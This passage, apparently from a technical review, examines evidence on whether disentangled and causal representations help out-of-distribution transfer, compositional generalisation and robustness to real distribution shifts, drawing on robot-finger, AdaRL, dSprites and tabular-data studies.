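Most of the adaptation experiments gave the learner its variables, but Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) started from images in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. The scene was much like the one in the cube photographs, with a jointed robot finger and a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. They trained encoders on simulated images, then tested simple predictors on cube colours the predictors had not seen and on photographs of the real robot. Disentanglement helped when the encoder had seen the new colours, and made little difference when it had not. A follow-up study of 11,520 robot-control policies found no benefit from disentanglement after controlling for how much usable information the representations held.

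### A million simulated images

The scene has seven factors: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, which rules out some combinations and makes the factors partly correlated. About 1.52 billion scenes remain, and the data set contains a million of them. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot from the same viewpoint and recorded all seven factors for each.

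They trained 1,080 β-VAEs in 108 configurations, with ten random seeds each. The configurations varied in supervision (none or weak), the value of β (three options), the schedule for phasing in the penalty (three options), code length (10, 25 or 50 coordinates), and whether the input images had added noise. For weak supervision they used 500,000 pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Only weakly supervised models became highly disentangled, and 29 per cent of them had a DCI score above 0.99. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) had likewise found that existing methods fail to separate strongly correlated factors, and that weak supervision can correct this.

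When the researchers varied one coordinate at a time in the highly disentangled models, the decoders produced impossible scenes in which the fingertip passed through the cube. These models represent the finger and cube separately, but not the physical constraint that one cannot pass through the other. The study therefore tests disentangled representations rather than full causal ones.

### New data for the predictor or for the encoder

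Suppose the encoder is trained on images of red and blue cubes, and a predictor is then trained to predict the cube's position from the encoder's codes for red cubes only. Dittadi and colleagues call a test on blue cubes OOD1, because the encoder was trained on blue cubes but the predictor was not. They call a test on green cubes OOD2, because neither was trained on green cubes. In practice, OOD1 requires collecting unlabelled images of the new conditions in advance.

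The real-robot experiment used eight colours for the encoder and kept four more for OOD2. The researchers trained boosted trees and small neural networks on 10,000 labelled images to predict each factor. They scaled every factor from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute errors, leaving out colour.

| Test | Labelled images for the predictor | Test images | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
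|---|---|---|---|
| OOD1 | One colour, or four of the eight | The encoder's other colours | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| OOD2, simulated | All eight colours | Four colours new to the encoder | Weak but noticeable for trees, minimal for neural networks |
| OOD2, real | All eight colours | Photographs of the robot | Minor at best |

In OOD1, highly disentangled codes gave very low absolute errors, except with the neural network trained on a single colour, which seems to have overfitted. Otherwise, neural networks did better mainly when disentanglement was very high. Dittadi and colleagues had expected trees, which use one coordinate at a time, to benefit more from disentanglement.

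In OOD2, the encoder itself can fail, because an unfamiliar colour may shift the coordinate that used to track position. A predictor that relies on that coordinate will then be wrong, even if the representation was well disentangled on red and blue cubes.

Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped much more in this setting. It significantly reduced OOD2 error and had no effect on OOD1 error, as one would expect if it makes the encoder less sensitive to unfamiliar images. With noise, the average error in the cube's position was below 5 per cent of its range on each axis, even in real photographs. But part of the gain may come from the researchers' knowledge of the test conditions, because the noise included coarse light and dark patches that they had designed by eye to resemble the lighting effects in the real images.

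### Whether weak supervision explains the gains

The researchers computed these results over all 1,080 models, and the highly disentangled ones had all been trained with weak supervision. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the code's structure from that of the extra training information. That information is closely related to the OOD1 test. From a pair of images that differ only in the cube's colour, the encoder can learn which pixel changes leave the finger and the cube's position unchanged, and the test measures whether predictions of position stay accurate when the colour changes.

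Weak supervision probably isn't the whole explanation, because trees gained more than neural networks from the same codes. If the image pairs had simply made the codes more informative, both should have gained about equally. The difference suggests that separate coordinates matter as well. A direct test would be to rotate the best codes at random and retrain the trees. Rotation loses no information, so any rise in error would come from losing the separate coordinates.

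Differences in how much information the representations contain could still explain some of the correlation. Dittadi's thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), describes models with β = 4 that ignored the cube's rotation. Rotating the cube changes few pixels, so encoding the rotation would have improved reconstruction too little to offset the strong penalty. The decoder instead drew a cylinder, which is roughly a cube averaged over its rotations. A predictor can't recover the rotation from such a representation, whatever the test colour.

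The study also didn't include the natural baseline, an encoder trained directly on the true factor values. These labels were available, because making pairs that differ in one factor required a simulator that could hold the other six fixed, and such a simulator also provides the value of every factor. A strong correlation between disentanglement and performance among disentangled models doesn't show that they would outperform this baseline. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), disentanglement correlated with OOD performance at 0.63, yet the disentangled models did worse overall than ordinary supervised networks.

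### Policies for reaching and pushing

Predicting a cube's position is easier than acting on it. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used the same robot to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current observation.

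The researchers trained 240 encoders, half of them with weak supervision, each with a ten-dimensional output. They then froze each encoder and trained policies on its output in simulation, using four cube colours. For the first task, reaching the cube, they trained 20 policies per encoder, 4,800 in all. For the harder task of pushing the cube to a goal, they trained 960 policies on 96 of the encoders. They repeated both sets with an L1 penalty on the first layer of the policy network, which favours using few inputs, bringing the total to 11,520 policies.

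Nearly all the policies learned their task. The researchers then looked for properties of the encoder that predicted success under new conditions. The best predictor was a generalisation score, which measures how well a small neural network predicts the factors under the same kind of shift. The table gives final rank correlations with reward on the reaching task.

| Property of the encoder | Colours new to the encoder, no L1 penalty | Colours new to the encoder, with L1 penalty |
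|---|---|---|
| Generalisation score on new simulated colours | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Generalisation score on real photographs | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DCI disentanglement | −0.01 | −0.03 |

For colours that were new only to the policy, DCI correlated weakly with reward, at 0.12 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. The correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small neural network could recover the factors from each code under ordinary conditions. They conclude that disentanglement does not seem useful in itself for OOD generalisation on these tasks. As in the puzzle experiments, the adjustment may remove a little of disentanglement's real effect, but the unadjusted correlation was already small.

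Disentanglement should have helped most with the L1 penalty. The penalty improved generalisation to new colours, but the improvement had no clear link with disentanglement. One likely reason is that sparse prediction helps most when there are many coordinates and few examples, whereas here the code had only ten coordinates and the reaching policies trained for about 2,400 episodes. The policies also received the joint angles directly, so they needed the encoder mainly to locate the cube.

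The study contains some of the most direct evidence on sample efficiency in control. The researchers saved the reaching policies at several points in training and compared their rewards. After 20,000 of 400,000 steps, or about 120 episodes, policies with more disentangled encoders tended to earn higher rewards. The rank correlation between DCI and training reward was 0.40 without the penalty and 0.54 with it, but these fell to −0.12 and 0.08 after the same adjustment for readable information. Agents with more disentangled codes therefore seem to have learned faster because a neural network could recover the factors from those codes. On the pushing task, many of the early correlations were much weaker, perhaps because an agent must learn to reach the cube before it can learn to push it.

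### Tests on the real robot

Träuble and colleagues next ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, without further training. Policies did better if their encoders had been trained on noisy images or had high generalisation scores, especially on real photographs. The researchers then chose 50 policies with high scores on real photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80 per cent of these policies brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of the cube. Some pushing policies also worked on the real robot, but the researchers showed selected episodes rather than reporting a success rate.

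The policies never trained on the real robot, but choosing the best 50 required labelled photographs of it. Transfer without any real data would probably have been less successful. Still, labelling some photographs takes much less work than training a policy on a physical machine, and the score is useful for choosing an encoder. It also makes DCI unnecessary for that purpose, because anyone with factor labels can measure prediction error under the shift directly.

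In simulation, the policies also worked when a sphere replaced the cube, although none of the encoders had seen a sphere. When the sphere had one of the training colours, every policy tested came within 5 centimetres of it on average. When the colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70 per cent of the policies still did. This held for nearly all the encoders, disentangled or not, so it is better evidence that policies can reach an object despite an unfamiliar shape than that any kind of representation is robust.

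### Adapting to new physics from 50 samples

The robot encoders contained no account of how an action changes the scene. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, included one, and aimed to adapt a policy to changed physics from a few samples. Their model divides the hidden state of a game into components $s_1, \ldots, s_d$ and computes each from the previous state, the action a and some numbers $\theta_k$ that describe domain k:

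$$s_{i,t} = f_i(\mathbf{c}_i \odot \mathbf{s}_{t-1},\; b_i a_{t-1},\; \mathbf{m}_i \odot \boldsymbol{\theta}_k,\; \epsilon_{i,t})$$

Here $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is noise, and $\mathbf{c}_i$, $b_i$ and $\mathbf{m}_i$ are masks of zeros and ones that record what affects component i. The masks define a graph whose arrows run forward in time. The functions and masks stay the same across domains, and only $\theta_k$ changes.

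AdaRL uses the graph to identify which components can affect present or future reward, and its policy uses only those and the relevant parts of $\theta_k$. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, stronger gravity requires different actions but a change of colour does not. AdaRL therefore learns a single policy that takes gravity as an input. In a new domain, it estimates gravity from a few samples and changes nothing else.

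Huang and colleagues tested this on modified versions of Cartpole and the video game Pong. The table gives average scores when the agent saw only images and had 50 samples from the target domain. In every row, the changed property lay outside its range in the source domains.

| Game and change | No transfer method | Best rival | AdaRL without the graph | AdaRL | Trained fully on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
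| Cartpole, heavier cart | 216 | 1,033 | 1,220 | 1,468 | 1,499 |
| Cartpole, noisier images | 1,003 | 3,299 | 2,019 | 3,641 | 4,465 |
| Pong, rotated screen | 6.4 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| Pong, new image size | 6.6 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Pong, new colours | 8.3 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

The most informative comparison is with the version without the graph, which treats everything as connected to everything else but is otherwise the same method. If the graph saves samples, its benefit should shrink as samples become plentiful, and it does in the published scores. With 20 or 50 target samples, the full method scored about 30 per cent more than the version without the graph, averaged over six changes to image-based Cartpole. The gain fell to 6 per cent with 10,000 samples. Nearly half of the gain at 20 and 50 samples came from one change, to images noisier than any in the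 source domains. The scores also varied a lot between runs, and the difference for the heavier cart was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that sparse structure helps an agent adapt, but the savings apply only to the target domain. For Cartpole, the agent first collected two million steps across five source domains (10,000 trials of 40 steps in each). Those domains also varied the same property that changed in the target. Gravity was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 in the source domains and 15 or 55 in the target, so the agent only had to estimate one number whose effect it had already learned. A kind of change absent from the source domains would be a harder test.

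It is also unclear whether AdaRL finds the true causal variables from images. Huang and colleagues proved that the data determine the graph when the agent observes the state directly, but their proof does not cover images. In the image experiments, the estimated $\theta_k$ rose steadily with the real gravity, mass and noise level. This shows that AdaRL measured what changed, but not that its state components matched the cart's position or the pole's angle.

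### From drawn shapes to photographs of objects

The robot photographs showed the same scene as the simulation. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) tested transfer between less similar images, from simple synthetic ones to photographs of everyday objects. They trained weakly supervised encoders on data sets with known factors, applied them to real images, and fitted boosted trees to predict each labelled factor from the encoders' outputs. To check whether each factor still had its own coordinate, they repeated the prediction using only the coordinate that tracked it best.

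The table shows the results for encoders trained on Color-dSprites, a set of flat coloured shapes, before they were adapted to the new images. Coil contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, and RGBD-Objects contains images of household objects against varied backgrounds. The last column gives the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Data set and factor | Whole code (%) | Best single coordinate (%) | Guessing (%) |
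|---|---|---|---|
| Coil: object | 23.3 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Coil: size | 38.6 | 33.2 | 11.1 |
| Coil: turntable angle | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| RGBD-Objects: category | 86.4 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| RGBD-Objects: camera height | 63.7 | 48.6 | 25.0 |
| RGBD-Objects: viewing angle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

After transfer, the encoders still captured much of the information about what an object is, but it was spread across several coordinates instead of one. DCI scores were 0.10 on Coil and 0.08 on RGBD-Objects, compared with 0.43 when the researchers transferred an encoder from plain to coloured dSprites. Size was the exception, probably because it looks much the same in both data sets. The encoders captured almost nothing about viewing angle, since flat shapes cannot rotate in depth.

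The researchers also continued training the encoders on the real images without labels. This raised accuracy on Coil objects from 23.3 to 44.2 per cent but barely improved disentanglement. Such fine-tuning sometimes did harm, although Dapueto and colleagues write that it never does. For example, it cut DCI from 0.10 to 0.05 when they moved an encoder from silhouettes of the Coil objects to the original photographs. Their main experiments also had no entangled encoder for comparison, so they can't show whether starting from a disentangled code helped. In the category results, as in those of the robot policies, a code can be useful after a shift without having separate coordinates.

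### Recent work on control

Researchers still present sample efficiency as a benefit of causal representations in reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes it to agents focusing on causal features and ignoring irrelevant ones. This requires only separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, which is all some recent systems try to do. *ManiVID-3D* (2025), for example, separates features that depend on the camera's viewpoint from those that do not, so a robot arm can keep working when the camera moves.

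Few of the newer experiments isolate the effect of the causal component. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on clean images of a racing game and a pendulum, then adds visual distractions. Performance improves significantly after the agents adapt to a small amount of data from the new setting. But the experiment only compares one causal method before and after adaptation, and a non-causal method might improve just as much with the same data.

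*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) has better controls, because the models it compares share the same encoder design and code length. It trains them to predict how a robot's actions will change the code of its camera image, using data from three types of robot, and tests them without adaptation on two others, Franka and Sawyer. The proposed model, A-JEPA, transferred better than the alternatives over predictions of up to 20 steps. Changing the robot is a much larger shift than changing the colour of a cube, because the body, the appearance and the effect of each command all change together. However, the experiment measures prediction, and policies would need a separate test. In the robot-finger studies, an encoder property that predicted errors well in one study had almost no relation to the success of policies in the next.

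## Generalising to new combinations of known factors

The robot studies mostly changed one factor at a time, such as the colour of a cube. A model may also meet familiar values in a new combination. For example, a model that has seen red squares and blue circles should be able to handle a red circle. Researchers call this compositional or combinatorial generalisation. Models with almost perfect disentanglement scores often fail at it, even though a representation that keeps colour and shape apart looks well suited to the task. These models' encoders can stop separating the factors when a combination is new, and their decoders can produce the wrong image even from a perfect representation.

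### Three levels of difficulty

If the training images contained only red squares and blue circles, a model could name the colour by looking at the shape. Experimenters therefore usually remove only some combinations from the training set and leave many in. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) showed that how much they remove makes a large difference. It used three tests, illustrated here with dSprites.

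The easiest test removes a single combination of all the factors from the training set. Dividing the range of each of the five factors into three gives 243 combinations, and the one removed was small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain rotations. The training set still contained almost identical pictures, such as the same ellipse turned a little further, so a model can pass this test by relying on resemblance, without combining the factors.

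The second test removes a whole range of combinations from training. The model never sees a square in the right half of the picture, whatever its size, rotation or vertical position, but it does see squares on the left and other shapes on the right. This removes about a sixth of the images, and the closest remaining ones differ more from the test images than in the first test.

The third test, extrapolation, removes some values of a factor from the training data, for example by leaving the right half of every image empty. Montero and colleagues point out that this does not test combination. Even a perfect representation of the familiar positions may not help with positions that no training image contains.

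### Decoders that start from a perfect code

Montero and colleagues trained several kinds of VAE on dSprites and Shapes3D without labels, then had them reconstruct the missing images. The models' disentanglement scores varied widely, but all of them passed the first test and failed the other two. Disentanglement did affect the type of error. When a square appeared on the right, less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had seen there.

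None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a lower average error but still failed to draw the missing combinations.

They then tried a task that requires combining factors. The model receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. The table shows its reconstruction loss (lower is better) on dSprites.

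| Test | Disentanglement score | Loss on training combinations | Loss on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination missing | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations missing | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| New factor values | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task to look for the cause of decoder failures. A network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate inputs, and has to draw one soft-edged spot at that position on an N-by-N grid. The training set has no spots in a central or corner region, but it includes every value of x and every value of y.

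When the researchers gave these networks a position in the missing region, they drew several spots instead of one. Writing D for the network, its output was roughly

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar y) + D(\bar x, y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages of the position codes in the training set. The first term gives spots with the right x at familiar heights, and the second gives spots with the right y at familiar horizontal positions. The network therefore overlays memorised pictures that each match one of the two inputs. The inputs start out separate, but Liang and colleagues found that the layers after them gradually mix x and y again.

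They found two ways to prevent this. One gives every value of x and y its own N-by-N grid of weights and penalises high-rank grids, which take many separate row-and-column patterns to describe. A vertical stripe has rank 1, because every row repeats the same pattern. With the penalty, the grids for x and y tended to become vertical and horizontal stripes, and later layers could place a spot where two stripes cross. The networks without the penalty had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest error on missing ones.

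The other method adds pictures of the stripes themselves to the training data, one for each x and one for each y. A network trained only on stripes draws a cross at a missing position. If the training data also includes a modest number of ordinary spots, all outside the missing region, the network draws a proper spot there. The number of images needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, where N is the width of the picture, but only in proportion to N with the combined set.

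This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but every network in the comparison already had a disentangled input, so the gain came from teaching the network what each factor does to the pixels. Position is easy to teach this way, since a stripe shows one coordinate without the other. The equivalent for the cube photographs is less clear, because nobody can photograph metal without photographing a metal object. Liang and colleagues accept that their task is a toy and that their methods may not work for all kinds of factor.

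### Encoders that misplace new combinations

Many applications need to recognise a scene rather than draw it, so a failing decoder might not matter if the encoder still works. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested the encoders by comparing the codes for missing combinations with the positions they should have had. They used the redrawing task again because it produces highly disentangled codes. The encoders often put the codes for missing combinations in the wrong place. For example, the code for a square on the right shifted towards the codes for combinations in the training set.

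They then tested encoders without training a decoder alongside them. One set learned to predict the true factor values from labelled images and showed the same shift. In another test, they trained a decoder on every combination, froze it, and trained a new encoder with some combinations missing. This encoder also misplaced most images of the missing combinations, so a faulty decoder can't be the explanation.

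Some missing combinations caused little trouble. The table shows reconstruction errors for one family of models, Wasserstein autoencoders, which are closely related to VAEs. The researchers trained two versions for each case, and the table gives the errors for the more disentangled one. Errors are comparable only within a data set.

| Data set | Missing combination | DCI disentanglement | Error on training combinations | Error on missing combinations |
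|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares on the right | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | Pill shapes in blue or purple | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| Shapes3D | Certain floor colours with certain wall colours | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's positions | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

*Lost in Latent Space* explains the difference by whether the two factors affect the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the image, so a model can learn each on its own. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they interact. The researchers conclude that the failing models lack a causal model of how factors produce an image. In terms of the cube photographs, the models have separated the factors without learning how the mixing function combines them.

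Another experiment in the same study shows that interaction between factors can't be the whole explanation, and the distance to the nearest training images also seems to matter. The experiment used a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the code to every pixel and adds that pixel's coordinates. When the pictures contained only circles and the missing region was in the centre, the loss rose only from 116 to 158, even though x and y jointly determine every pixel of the circle. When the missing region was a corner, it rose from 114 to 4,313. Training images surround a gap in the centre on all sides, so the model can interpolate across it, which it can't do for a corner. Adding a second shape and removing only one of the two from the centre made the model fail there too, which suggests that interaction still matters.

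### Predicting factors directly

Schott and colleagues, in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested a much wider range of models. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including disentangled autoencoders, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. The data were dSprites, Shapes3D, real photographs from MPI3D, and a new set of generated celebrity faces. Each model predicted the factor values after training on about 30 per cent of the images. The test images contained new combinations of factor values, values between those in training, or values outside the training range.

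Accuracy generally fell on all three tests compared with a random split of the same data, and it fell most on the MPI3D photographs. Shapes3D was the main exception, with fairly good results except on extrapolation. The researchers suggest this is because the floor, walls and object in its images are always in much the same place, which fits the explanation based on separate pixels.

The models made similar mistakes when extrapolating, whatever their design. To measure these mistakes, the researchers divided the distance between the prediction and the training mean by the distance between the true value and that mean. Suppose the lamp's brightness averaged 3 in training and never exceeded 6. If a model predicts 5 for a lamp at 9, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or 0.33. Most ratios were between 0 and 1, so the models' predictions for unfamiliar values were usually too close to the training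 mean. On all the data sets except the faces, different models' predictions had a correlation of 0.57 or more with one another, but −0.48 or less with the true values.

The models made these errors mostly on the unfamiliar factor. When only the object's size was new, they still predicted its position nearly as well as on a random split, though less consistently. Advocates of causal representations expect this pattern, but ordinary supervised networks showed it here too, so it is not evidence that a model has learned a disentangled code.

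Schott and colleagues also gave a small predictor the true factors of the test images, with only their order and signs changed, and it explained at least 99 per cent of the variance. Montero and colleagues' decoder had received similar information and failed. The difference is that a predictor only has to copy each value from the right coordinate, whereas a decoder has to learn how the values jointly produce pixels.

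### Separate processing for each factor

The results so far are hard to compare because the tests differ greatly in difficulty. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) put the tests on a single scale using a similarity index c, the smallest number of relevant factor values that a test image may share with its closest training image.

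Suppose the relevant factors are size, shape and colour, and the test image is a small blue cube. At c = 2, the training set has no small blue cubes but may have small blue spheres and large blue cubes. At c = 1, it has no small blue objects, no blue cubes and no small cubes. At c = 0, some test values never appear in training. Earlier methods tested one pair of factors at a time, with a new training run for each. This method needs one run for each value of c. It also keeps the size of the training set fixed, so a smaller training set can't explain lower accuracy.

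The researchers trained more than 5,000 supervised models on six data sets. No model could extrapolate at c = 0, while nearly all were perfect when the test combinations also appeared in training. Between these extremes, accuracy generally rose with c. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100 per cent when test images could share two or more values with a training image, but struggled at c = 1. A model that appears compositional on an easy split can therefore fail on a stricter one.

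Networks that processed each factor separately did best. The most extreme design, which has a complete network for each factor, was on average 21.38 per cent more accurate than ConvNeXt, the strongest ordinary network. These designs are large, so Camposampiero and colleagues also built Attribute Invariant Networks, which have separate first and output layers for each factor but share all the layers in between. The table gives the percentage of test images for which a model predicted every relevant factor correctly. I-RAVEN contains puzzle pictures, and CLEVR contains rendered scenes with simple objects.

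| Data set | Ordinary ResNet-18 (%) | Attribute Invariant Network (%) | Separate networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

The Attribute Invariant Networks scored an average of 23.43 points higher than the ordinary network across all six data sets. They used only 6 to 16 per cent more parameters, compared with 300 to 600 per cent more for the separate networks, so their extra size is unlikely to explain the gain.

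This is the strongest evidence for separating factors, although it concerns how a network processes an image rather than the score of a learned code. The design also needs labels for every relevant factor, which representation learning usually tries to avoid. It doesn't guarantee separation either, because the first layer used for shape still receives the whole image, even though errors in predicting colour don't affect it. If the training set has no blue cubes, that layer can learn to treat blue as evidence against a cube. This may be one reason even separate networks got nearly half of the CLEVR images wrong.

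### The geometry that linear classifiers need

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approach the problem from the other end. They assume that a model already handles every combination and derive what its code must look like. The encoder is fixed, and a linear classifier for each factor learns from a subset of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

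- Some region of the code space must correspond to every combination.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted subset must be right on all combinations.
- Retraining on a different permitted subset must leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

For factors with two values each, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, they prove that the code must be a sum of one vector per factor:

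$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of factor i in combination c. The change in the code from switching one factor must also be at right angles to the change from switching any other. The proof covers any training subset with one more than half of all the combinations, and also subsets made up of a starting combination plus one variant for each factor. With ten factors, the first kind has 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second has 11.

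An invented example with two factors shows why the right angle matters. A wooden cube on the left has the code (0, 0), moving it to the right adds (3, 0), and changing wood to metal adds (0, 2), so the four codes form a rectangle. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. If the training data include every combination except a metal cube on the right, that boundary separates wood from metal at a height of 1. The missing cube has the code (3, 2), which is on the correct side.

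If metal adds (−1.5, 2) instead, the code is still a sum of one vector per factor, but the vectors are no longer perpendicular. The widest-margin boundary now runs midway between (0, 0) and (−1.5, 2), perpendicular to the line joining them, and the classifier labels an object "metal" when $-1.5z_1 + 2z_2 > 3.125$. The missing cube has the code (1.5, 2), which gives 1.75, so the classifier wrongly labels it "wood", even though it gets all three training combinations right.

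Uselis and colleagues also prove that, in the same two-valued setting, this geometry is sufficient for linear classifiers to generalise. A separate result shows that k factors require at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has.

They then measured how closely pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model trained on images and text) and DINO, match this geometry. Sums of one vector per factor explained 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation in the codes, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The directions for different factors had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means they are at right angles, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. Encoders whose codes fitted these sums better also gave classifiers that were more accurate on unseen combinations.

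This correlation is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. The researchers calculated the fit from codes for the whole data set, including the test combinations, so a good fit already implies that those codes are roughly where the theory predicts. The combinations were also new only to the classifier, as in the robot study's OOD1 test, and the encoder's pretraining data may have included similar ones. The three requirements are also strict, particularly the third, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation.

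### Whether disentanglement is necessary or sufficient

Generalising to new combinations does not require disentanglement in the usual sense of one coordinate per factor. Rotating a code preserves the sums and right angles in Uselis and colleagues' theorem, so a code with a DCI score of 0 can still support perfect linear classification of new combinations. The geometry in the theorem is itself necessary only under the theorem's assumptions, which include linear classifiers. A model can succeed on the easiest tests by relying only on resemblance to the training images.

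Disentanglement is sufficient for predicting the factors only if it holds for every combination, including those missing from training. Prediction is then trivial, as Schott and colleagues found with the true factor values. Even then, disentanglement is not sufficient for drawing images of new combinations, since decoders given the true values failed at this.

Most methods can separate the factors only on the training images, because training doesn't reward separation on any others. Identifiability theorems don't remove the problem, because their guarantees cover neither new combinations of factors nor new factor values.

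## Causal features and invariance methods on real distribution shifts

Even a representation that separates the factors perfectly leaves open which of them the downstream predictor should use. In theory, using only the direct causes of the target gives the lowest possible worst-case error under certain conditions. On real tabular data, however, models restricted to causal features have not been more accurate in new domains than models that use every feature. Image classifiers trained to ignore unstable correlations have not reliably outperformed ordinarily trained ones either. This may be partly because most standard benchmarks contain few of the shifts the theory addresses.

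### The worst-case guarantee

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate a guarantee that Meinshausen published in 2018. Suppose the target Y equals a function $f_{\text{causal}}$ of its direct causes plus noise. Then

$$f_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_f \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{loss}(Y, f(X))]$$

where Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features X to any values they like. No other predictor has a lower worst-case error over these distributions.

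For example, suppose we want to predict the cube's position C from the finger's position F, which is its cause, and from the reading S of a sensor under the table, which is its effect:

$$C = F + U, \qquad S = C + V$$

Let F, U and V be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from both features is (F + S)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. The best prediction from the finger alone is F, with an error of 1. If the sensor drifts by an amount b, the error of the two-feature model becomes $0.5 + b^2/4$, while the error of the finger-only model stays at 1. A drift of 10 raises the two-feature error to 25.5. Because the drift can be any size, the error has no upper limit for any model that gives the sensor a fixed nonzero weight.

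However, the two-feature model remains better until the drift exceeds about 1.4. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only after a strong shift. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a user who expects mild shifts may get higher error by relying on it.

It also depends on three conditions:

- The features include every direct cause of the target.
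- The target depends on its causes in the same way in every domain.
- The domains differ only through interventions on the features.

A learner also has to estimate the causal relation correctly from its training data, which is hard if an unmeasured variable affects both a feature and the target.

### Sixteen tasks with named features

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural distribution shifts. The columns have plain meanings, such as age or education, so they could use published studies and expert advice to decide which columns affect the target.

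A feature counted as "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included features that only plausibly affect the target and features that the target may affect in turn. "Anti-causal" features are almost certainly effects of the target. In the diabetes task, the causal group contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis, and high blood pressure was anti-causal.

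The sets of causal features were often small. The dataset for predicting deaths in hospital had 7,491 features, of which 1,445 were arguably causal and only 5 were causal.

For each group of features, the researchers trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for shifted data. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, so the test domain did not influence the choice. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

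In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the causal features in every task. The gaps varied a lot between tasks. Accuracies in the new domain ranged from about 82 to 84 per cent in the diabetes task, and from about 60 to 80 per cent in the income task.

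The models with only causal features were less accurate overall, and their accuracy was generally no more stable. In 7 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains for the models with all the features. The causal models had a clearly smaller fall only when predicting hospital deaths, because they gave nearly everyone the same label. They gave nearly everyone the same label in 7 tasks, which suggests that the strict causal groups left out important causes and so broke the guarantee's first condition.

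The arguably causal groups are a fairer test because they were meant to include all the causes in each table. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the fall in accuracy for models using these groups was indistinguishable from the fall for models using all the features.

Adding anti-causal features (effects of the target) to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better in the training domains than always guessing the most common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. The sensor example shows how they can still help, because an effect carries information about the target that the causes lack, and it remains useful until its link with the target changes a great deal.

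Nastl and Hardt also looked for subsets of features that beat the full set, by removing causal features one at a time and by drawing 500 random subsets for each task. They found such subsets only in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is among the clearest causes in the study, so this exception also goes against the rule of selecting causal features. Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result.

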